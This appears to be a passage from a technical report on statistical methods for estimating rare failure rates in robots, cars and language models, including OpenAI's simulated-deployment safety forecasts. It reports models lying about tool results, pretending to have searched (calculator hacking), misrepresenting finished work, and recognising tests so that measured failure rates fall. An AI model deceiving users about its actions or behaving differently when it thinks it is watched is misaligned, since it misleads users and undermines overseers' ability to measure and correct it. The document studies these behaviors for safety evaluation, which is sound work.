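| π<sub>0</sub>, without the hardest position | About 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

The hardest position was difficult in both reality and simulation, which accounted for much of the correlation between the two. At the other three positions, simulated results didn't predict which real attempts would go well.

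A correlation of 0.72 would allow a saving of about 48% with the best coefficient. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they fixed β at 1 and partly because they used intervals that are valid for any sample size. Their caution was reasonable, because the intervals of Luo and colleagues use a variance estimated from the pairs, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the intervals of Luo and colleagues contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

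The guarantee for the more cautious intervals also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones, which was only roughly true in the experiment. The 120 or so real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, and the extra simulated objects came from a public collection, filtered to resemble them. If the extra objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be biased.

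These experiments measure one policy at a time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials, and that existing methods for combining them with simulation don't address comparisons between policies. A formula from Chen and colleagues could be used for such comparisons. If both policies run on the same cases, how much the cheap test helps depends on how well it predicts the difference between their results, which can be much harder or easier than predicting either result alone.

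### Why rare yes-or-no failures gain little

Let s be the share of costly failures that the cheap test catches, and v the share of its alarms that are right. If the costly failure rate is μ, both tests fail in sμ of all cases, so the cheap test's failure rate is sμ/v. The variance of a rare yes-or-no result is about equal to its rate, which gives

$$\rho\approx\frac{s\mu}{\sqrt{\mu\cdot s\mu/v}}=\sqrt{sv}$$

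With s = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the correlation is 0.63 and ρ² is 0.4. Even with unlimited cheap runs, the evaluator still needs 60% as many costly runs as without them. The best coefficient β is about v, or 0.5 here, because only half of the alarms are real failures. Subtracting the whole gap (β = 1) would not reduce the number of costly runs needed.

Cutting the number of human labels tenfold requires s and v both to be about 95%, and cutting it a hundredfold requires 99.5%. A high v is especially hard to reach when failures are rare. Suppose an automatic judge catches 80% of a language model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the answers the judge flags are harmful, and using its verdicts as a control variate saves about 0.6% of the human labels.

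Chen and colleagues show the same effect with skin cancer images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier ranked a random melanoma image above a random harmless one 83% of the time. Its predictions for 10,000 extra images reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed by 3%, from 1,334 to 1,296.

For two yes-or-no results, Chen and colleagues show that the correction with the best coefficient has the lowest variance of any estimator that is unbiased in large samples, given the same randomly drawn cases. An evaluator can do better by choosing which cases get the costly test, as when carrying over a proposal. With s = 0.8 and v = 0.5, sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately in the best proportions can cut the number of costly tests almost fivefold, because false alarms then use up few of those tests.

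The limit of 1.7 also ignores the cost of the cheap runs. Let c be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of a costly one. A formula that Chaudhuri and Willcox give for the best split of a fixed budget implies that pairing multiplies the variance by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

At ρ² = 0.4, a cheap test that runs 30 times faster than the costly one lowers the variance by 21%. A test that runs four times faster raises it by 19%, so the evaluator should spend the whole budget on costly runs. The cheap test has to be about eight times faster to break even.

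The two driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared fall well short of this. Neither reproduced more than 25.4% of the other's failures, so pairing them could save at most about 6% of the runs on the slower simulator, and the other simulator was at most four times faster.

### Graded severity measures

If the cheap test gives a graded score, the evaluator should keep the score instead of reducing it to pass or fail. For example, the earlier simulator overestimates every stopping distance by two meters, so moving the collision threshold by two meters would make all its verdicts agree with the real car's. More generally, Chen and colleagues show that the best choice for G is the probability of a failure on the costly test given the cheap score. The evaluator has to estimate that probability from the pairs, which is difficult if few of them contain a failure.

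If the costly test is graded too, the evaluator can estimate how severe the bad cases are instead of how often they cross a threshold. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average severity of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In 1,000 paired runs, about 50 contribute directly to that average, even if none of them is a crash. For severity y and a worst share of 1 − α, it equals

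$$\min_\gamma\left\{\gamma+\frac{E[\max(y-\gamma,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

The correction applies to the expectation in this formula. The cheap test therefore has to predict how far each case exceeds γ, and a high correlation among ordinary cases is not enough.

A related measure, the buffered probability of failure, is the share of cases, counted from the most severe down, whose average severity equals the failure threshold. It is normally at least as high as the failure rate, which makes it a conservative measure. If severity has an exponential tail, it is about 2.7 times the failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about 2.7 in a million, still far too low to measure with a few thousand runs.

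Graded measures are most useful when near misses matter in themselves, or when an evaluator wants to compare versions of a system that rarely fails. They don't replace the failure rate, because two cars with the same average severity in their worst 5% of drives can have very different crash rates. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave tail measures to future work.

### Correcting reweighted samples

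An evaluator who already samples from a proposal distribution can add the correction at little cost. Pham and Gorodetsky run both tests on the cases drawn from the proposal q and multiply both results by the weight w = p/q:

$$\hat\mu=\overline{wF}_{\text{paired}}-\beta\,\big(\overline{wG}_{\text{paired}}-\overline{wG}_{\text{extra}}\big)$$

The extra cheap runs also come from q. The estimate is unbiased under the same condition as ordinary reweighting. In structural-engineering problems, the correction lowered the variance by up to 50% compared with reweighting alone. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) also reports that adding control variates consistently improved reweighted tests of overtaking.

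The gain disappears if the proposal matches the cheap test's failures exactly. Every sampled case then fails the cheap test with the same weight, so the cheap results don't vary and can't cancel any random error.

Pham and Gorodetsky demonstrate this with a standard normal variable x. The costly test fails when x exceeds 3, and the cheap test fails when it exceeds 2.8. If the proposal covers all values above 1.6, about 2.5% of its samples are costly failures, and the correction can cut the variance roughly in half. If it covers only values above 2.8, about 53% of its samples are costly failures and the correction does nothing. Yet the narrower proposal gives a variance about 21 times lower than the wider one with the correction. The narrower proposal is safe here only because every costly failure is also a cheap one. If the cheap test missed some, the evaluator would need a wider proposal,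 and the correction could then recover part of the lost precision.

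## From a realistic test to real use: what simulated deployments have shown

The methods described so far can give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the realistic test, but the rate in real use may still differ. Suppose a model fails on one finance request in 1,000 and on nothing else, and half of those failures happen after a banking tool times out. If finance makes up 4% of real requests, the failure rate in use is 4 in 100,000. A test in which finance makes up only 2% of requests and the simulated tool never times out would give a rate of 1 in 100,000.

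An evaluator who learns the real mix of requests can reweight the test results to match it. Reweighting can't account for failures after timeouts, because the test never produces them. Measuring the whole gap between the test and real use requires comparing the two, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT.

### Replaying old conversations

In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, researchers choose random user messages from people's conversations with an older model, delete everything after them, and have a new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each new reply for a list of unwanted behaviors, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use. The method samples directly from the old conversations, which serve as the reference distribution, so it uses no proposal distribution or weights.

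After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They did this for 20 behaviors, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about tool results. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests sent through OpenAI's API, so the results may not hold for those uses.

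The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test, because the researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulator and registered a revised set on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

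### How close the forecasts came

Across the GPT-5 series, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's real rate | Estimate from challenging prompts |
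|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was about 21 times too low. An error that large can't be due to chance, since 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

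Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from 2 to 322 in 100,000. Over a range that wide, any method that could tell common behaviors from uncommon ones would have a high correlation, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample size for each of the three earlier models, about 200,000 conversations. A sample of that size would contain one failure on average if the failure occurred at the limiting rate, and 37% of samples would contain none. At a billion requests a day, a failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times a day.

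The researchers also search the simulated replies for behaviors that nobody has listed yet. The only important new behavior they know of in these releases is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Looking back, they found that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behavior, so it is little evidence of how well the audit finds rare ones.

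An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misaligned behavior. The researchers conclude that any new type occurred at most about 3 times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every new type with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there are at most ten new types.

### Separating the simulator's error from changes in what users ask

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real product or because people ask the new model different things. The researchers separated these errors by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, after its release, with prompts from its own users. (A prompt here means the whole conversation up to the reply.) Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers prompts from its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate.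 Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old prompts, because the model and the simulator stay the same. The second measures the simulator's error, because the model and the source of the prompts stay the same. The two can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck, as it would be if old prompts halved the rate and the simulator doubled it.

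The simulator caused most of the largest errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking therefore implies that the simulator alone made that estimate at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

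Before GPT-5.4 has users, an evaluator can't run it on their prompts, but can measure the simulator's error on the previous model. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 in 100,000, and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this scaling would have lowered the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25. It would have made four of the forecasts clearly better and two clearly worse, and nobody registered it in advance, so it needs testing on later releases. It would also fail if a new model used tools in ways that the old one didn't.

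The error from old prompts may be easier to reduce. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations instead of a sample from the whole period. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

### Cheaper sources of forecasts

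The simplest forecast is that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, this forecast did about as well as the simulation. Based on the published rates, both had a median error of a factor of about 1.5. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and the registered statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66).

The simulation's estimate was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split favors the simulation in the first group, because the previous rate is off by at least that factor there by definition. An evaluator also doesn't know before release which behaviors belong to that group.

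Still, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what has changed, and can never predict a change from the previous model's rate. Lying about tools became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

OpenAI's usual evaluations use challenging prompts, which are real prompts that have led to misbehavior before. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers needed a way to convert the failure rate on challenging prompts into a real rate. For each kind of disallowed content, they plotted the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models and fitted a line to just those three points. When GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, the line gave an estimated real rate of 0.7 in 100,000, which was about 16 times too low.

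The simulation gave better estimates for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. It was also better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12, compared with 7 for challenging prompts. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts involved extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the rates were tied. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

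Both of these sources require private data. Outside evaluators can instead replay WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In tests on three models with 100,000 of these conversations, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

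*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though the original conversations were with older models and could not have contained it.

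For six behaviors that matter most for agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger than for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that gap, since so few forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the conversations contain few of the situations agents face.

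Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For replies that conceal uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare the model's reasoning with what it told the user.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on the same WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a tendency toward serious misbehavior, or that common faults such as made-up facts largely determine the Petri scores too. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. The rankings agree only on the order of the models,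 which isn't evidence that either method gives the right rates.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the original files and services may no longer be available. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. It replayed about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The model simulating the tools had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

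A judge based on GPT-5.4 measured realism by comparing a real and a simulated version of the same task and picking the one it thought was real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulation can pass this test and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file only after an unusual permission error that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If the simulated tools never return that error, the judge will find nothing odd in nearly all the pairs, but the simulated agent will never delete the wrong file. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. This is one reason to show the simulator the original run.

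Comparing failure rates is more direct. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behavior were close to the real ones, with differences roughly within the margin of error. That check covers behaviors common enough to measure. Because the same model produced the original runs, the simulator could also often reuse their tool results. Those results are less useful for a new model that approaches a task differently.

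### Models that recognize tests

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The researchers measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, had monitors search the reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and had monitors search it for any thoughts about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

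| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

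The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

Remarks about alignment tests were rarer in the simulation than in real use. A reply to a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the difference arose because tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks. If so, the lower rate is a sign that the simulated tools produced too few errors and surprises.

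Suppose a model never fails on requests it recognizes as tests but fails on one in 1,000 of the others. If it recognizes 99% of the cheap tests, its failure rate on them will be one in 100,000. An evaluator who carries that rate over to real use will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100, and running more cheap tests won't reveal the error.

A proposal carried over from cheap tests can still mislead if the model recognizes some of those tests. Suppose it recognizes every cheap test about hacking but none about cooking. All the cheap failures will then be about cooking, so a proposal fitted to them will assign few costly runs to hacking. Even if the model doesn't recognize the costly test, most estimates will be too low because so few runs cover hacking. Pairing cheap and costly verdicts doesn't bias the estimate, but the cheap verdicts on hacking are all the same, so they can't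 cancel any random error there. If the model recognizes the costly test too, no method in this report can correct the estimate from test results alone.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model less likely to fail. It might break a rule because it has concluded that a contrived scenario can't hurt anyone. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 could recognize a test or wrote about one, but not how much this changed its failure rate. Monitors judged that thoughts about being tested affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

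### Forecasting failures among many more queries

A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI's researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting the results, but they haven't yet done so. Another option is to extrapolate from the failure probabilities of individual queries.

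Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) that might fail thousands of times in testing but succeed once in a million attempts in real use. Thousands of refusals alone give an evaluator no trend to extrapolate, but some queries come closer to succeeding than others, and the evaluator can measure how close.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their main method assumes that, for large n,

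$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-d}$$

where C and d are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend to larger n.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically succeeds once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had instead succeeded once in 32,000 tries, the last forecast would be nearly six times lower. So the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

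Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error than fitting a line to the highest ten, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

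Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can compute without writing any answers. A harmful answer can take many other forms, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and searched them for a key ingredient or step. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5. They excluded substances for which a query in a set of 100 had already succeeded at least half the time.

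The riskiest query isn't always the main danger. If users send n queries and query i has elicitation probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The largest forecast covered 500,000 queries, which the researchers simulated by drawing repeatedly from the original 100,000.

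Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling takes many answers per query. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to reduce that number, and Angell and colleagues later tried forecasting with their estimates from steered models. They took the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests from their earlier experiment and used 30% of them to forecast the risks among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries is riskier than τ is

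$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the test queries have a risk above one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one above that level. The forecasts closely matched the results for the held-out queries at several thresholds.

This formula uses only the observed shares, without the straight-line assumption of Jones and colleagues, so it can't forecast a risk higher than the highest in the test. For any τ above that value, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new queries.

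The trial was also easier than forecasting failure rates for new users. Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, and the new queries had new wording but no new subjects. They also used the same estimator for both groups, so if the steered model missed a kind of failure, the forecast and the result would both be too low and would still agree.

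Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and are independent of one another. The results for GPT-5.4 offer some support for the first assumption, since switching to its own users' prompts changed the simulated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. But those are average rates for behaviors common enough to count. A forecast for a billion queries depends on the rarest and riskiest ones, whose frequency could change much more without noticeably affecting the average. People who want to misuse a model also learn from one another, so after someone publishes a working jailbreak, a query that used to come up once in a million requests can become common within days.

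## Checking a transferred estimate

The standard error of a reweighted estimate is calculated from the same runs as the estimate, and it can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong. Evaluators therefore test the procedure before the realistic runs, while they can still change the proposal distribution, and examine the weights afterward.

The earlier driving example shows what each check can detect. Ordinary driving (A) makes up 99% of real use but only 2% of the realistic runs. The other runs are in rain by day (B) or at night (C). In 1,000 runs, the evaluator sees about 72 failures, all in rain, and estimates a failure rate of 2.9 in 10,000. If low sun, which the cheap simulator ignores, also causes failures in 2 of every 10,000 cases of ordinary driving, the true rate is 4.88 in 10,000.

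### Before the costly runs

The evaluator can start by listing the variables that only the realistic test contains, such as dirt on the laser scanner or the height of the sun. This takes some staff time but no test runs. The EU's rule on automated driving systems (2022 text, EUR-Lex) similarly requires manufacturers to justify the assumptions behind their simulators, show how those assumptions limit what the simulators can do, and describe the sources of uncertainty.

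The list can save thousands of runs. Suppose low sun occurs in 1% of ordinary drives, and the car fails in 2% of those drives and in no others. Then 150 realistic runs in low sun have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. An evaluator who didn't suspect low sun would need about 15,000 runs of ordinary driving for the same chance. But the list omits variables that nobody has thought of and those that both tests include but treat differently, as when a simulator includes rain but gets stopping distances on wet roads wrong.

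Next, the evaluator can run the cheap test on known failures from the realistic test or real use and count how many it reproduces. Pairing and fitted proposals work best when the cheap test reproduces most of these failures. The driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared would do badly on this check because each missed most of the failures found in the other.

Checking whether the cheap test reproduces known failures takes little time, but known failures may be hard to find. If the test reproduces all ten of ten known failures, it could still miss up to 26% of all realistic failures, at 95% confidence. With 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10%. Both figures assume that the known failures are a random sample of all realistic failures. Failures that the evaluator found by following up on results from the cheap test don't count, because the test is bound to reproduce them.

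If the proposal is ready, the evaluator can also calculate the weight p/q of each known failure and compare it with the expected total weight of all failures in the planned sample, which is the number of runs times the expected failure rate. In the driving example, that total is about 0.29. A known crash in low sun would have a weight of 49.5, so one such crash in the sample would outweigh all the other failures together. If a known failure's weight is close to or above the total, the proposal has a gap that the evaluator can fix before paying for any costly runs.

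The most thorough check at this stage is to try the whole procedure on a more common event that direct sampling can count. For a car, this might be stopping within a meter of another vehicle. If that happens in 5% of cases, 2,000 direct runs contain about 100 examples and give a reference rate with a relative error of about 10%. At 30 seconds each, the runs take about 17 hours on one machine. The evaluator then fits a proposal to near misses from the quick tests, reweights the results of the realistic tests and compares the resulting estimate with the reference rate. It helps to settle the procedure before looking at the direct count, as OpenAI did by registering its forecasts.

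Such a rehearsal can expose a mistake in p, a miscalculated weight or a proposal that is too narrow. But a method that works for a common event can fail for a rare one. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that takes a random walk through whole outputs of a language model. It gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but found no examples of tokens rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more compute than Iterative Unalignment. Versions of the cross-entropy method that needed far fewer samples on shorter outputs also lost that advantage on outputs of 50 tokens. An evaluator can reduce this risk by rehearsing on several events, with rates of perhaps 5%, 1% and 0.2%, and checking whether the error grows as the event becomes rarer.

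### Measuring the error in a rehearsal

Repeating a rehearsal gives many estimates of a known rate μ. Statisticians often summarize the accuracy of such estimates by the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)². For rare failures, this average can be misleading. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, because no estimate is below zero, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81 and one 100 times too high adds 9,801. The average depends heavily on rare, large overestimates, which may not appear in a limited number of repeats.

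In the driving example with low-sun failures, the true relative mean squared error of a 1,000-run estimate is about 41. Nearly all of it comes from the one experiment in 250 that contains a type A failure. An evaluator who repeats the experiment 100 times has a 67% chance of seeing no type A failures, and would then calculate a relative mean squared error of about 0.17.

Measuring improvement over direct sampling by relative mean squared error can also make a bad method look good. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the estimates were worst for a token with a rate of about one in ten billion, where they were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet that token showed the largest improvement. At that rate, direct sampling with 128 outputs has a relative mean squared error of about 78 million, while a method that always estimated zero would have an error of 1.

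Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error instead:

$$E_{0.95}=Q_{0.95}\left(\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu}\right|\right)$$

Here Q<sub>0.95</sub> is the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time gets an infinite score. To measure this error, Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 outputs from each trained proposal, split them into 500 batches of 128, and computed one estimate from each batch.

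The log error is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. For the same absolute difference, however, it is larger for an underestimate. If the true value is μ, estimates of 0.1μ and 1.9μ are both off by 0.9μ, but their base-10 log errors are 1 and 0.28. Yang and colleagues consider this appropriate for assessing risk because a severe underestimate can give false reassurance.

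In the driving example, the quantile log error is about 0.34, or a factor of 2.2, and most sets of 100 repeats would give a similar value. But the measure leaves out the worst 5% of estimates, including the one in 250 that is about 100 times too high. It also doesn't show that nearly all the other estimates are too low, so an evaluator should report the median estimate alongside it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. It lets evaluators choose how heavily to penalize underestimates:

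$$B(\mu,\hat\mu)=\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate at every value between the true rate and the estimate. A larger exponent α gives small values more weight. At α = 0, the loss is the ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate has nearly five times the loss of the high one.

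Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by μ<sup>α−2</sup> to compare events of different rarity. The scaled loss depends almost entirely on the factor by which the estimate is wrong. An optional setting gives the rarest events extra weight.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, whereas Wu and Hilton's main measure became infinite. They avoided infinite values by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which evaluators wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to 1% of the lowest true rate in the comparison, divided by the largest factor of error.

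Suppose the lowest rate is one in a billion and the largest factor is ten. At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for the rarest event has a loss of about 59, compared with about 3 for an estimate ten times too low. With the same settings, an estimate of zero for an event with a rate of one in 100,000 has a loss of about 6,300. A single zero for one of the more common events could therefore make up most of the average loss.

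The choice of α can also change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations with their own, which reaches rare activations through a series of intermediate levels. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on models with one and four layers, and the two methods nearly tied on a model with two. With heavy penalties for underestimates, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the results.

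Before it is multiplied by μ<sup>α−2</sup>, the loss is a proper scoring rule, so evaluators who are unsure of the true rate get the lowest expected loss by reporting the average of the rates they consider possible. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about 5 in 100,000, which is also the chance of a failure on the next run. Under the quantile log error, the best report would be 1 in 100,000, about a fifth of the average.

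Multiplying preserves this advantage only at α = 2, where the multiplier is 1. At α = 1.5, it gives the lower of the two possible rates ten times the weight of the higher one, and the best answer is again 1 in 100,000.

Both measures require the true rate, so evaluators can use them in a rehearsal but not on the final estimate.

### After the costly runs

For the final estimate, the evaluator can calculate the effective sample size among the failures from their weights:

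$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Both sums include only the runs that failed. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√n<sub>eff</sub>, so a relative error of 10% requires an effective sample size of about 100. In the driving example, the effective sample size is about 45, so the relative error is about 15%. The calculation takes no extra runs and shows whether the observed failures have very uneven weights. Yang and colleagues also use this effective sample size while training a proposal, once at least 10% of the outputs are failures. Before that, they use the effective sample size of the whole batch.

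The whole-sample figure for the driving example is only about 20. A good proposal deliberately assigns few runs to cases that seem safe, so a low figure isn't a fault in itself. But it means the experiment can establish little about ordinary driving. Twenty runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the failure rate for type A, which is hundreds of times the overall estimate.

The largest weight's share of the total is even simpler to calculate. If one failure has a share s of the total failure weight, the effective sample size is at most 1/s², and the relative error is at least about s. For a relative error of 10%, no single failure can have more than about 10% of the total weight. In the driving example, the largest share is about 5%, for a type B failure.

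These are the results for 1,000 runs when ordinary driving does fail 2 times in 10,000:

| | No type A failure in the sample | One type A failure in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Estimated failure rate (true rate 4.88 in 10,000) | 2.9 in 10,000 | About 500 in 10,000 |
| Effective sample size among failures | 45 | 1.0 |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 5% | 99% |

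The diagnostics work well in the second column, where the evaluator would probably notice the problem without them. In the first column, they show no problem even though the estimate is 41% too low.

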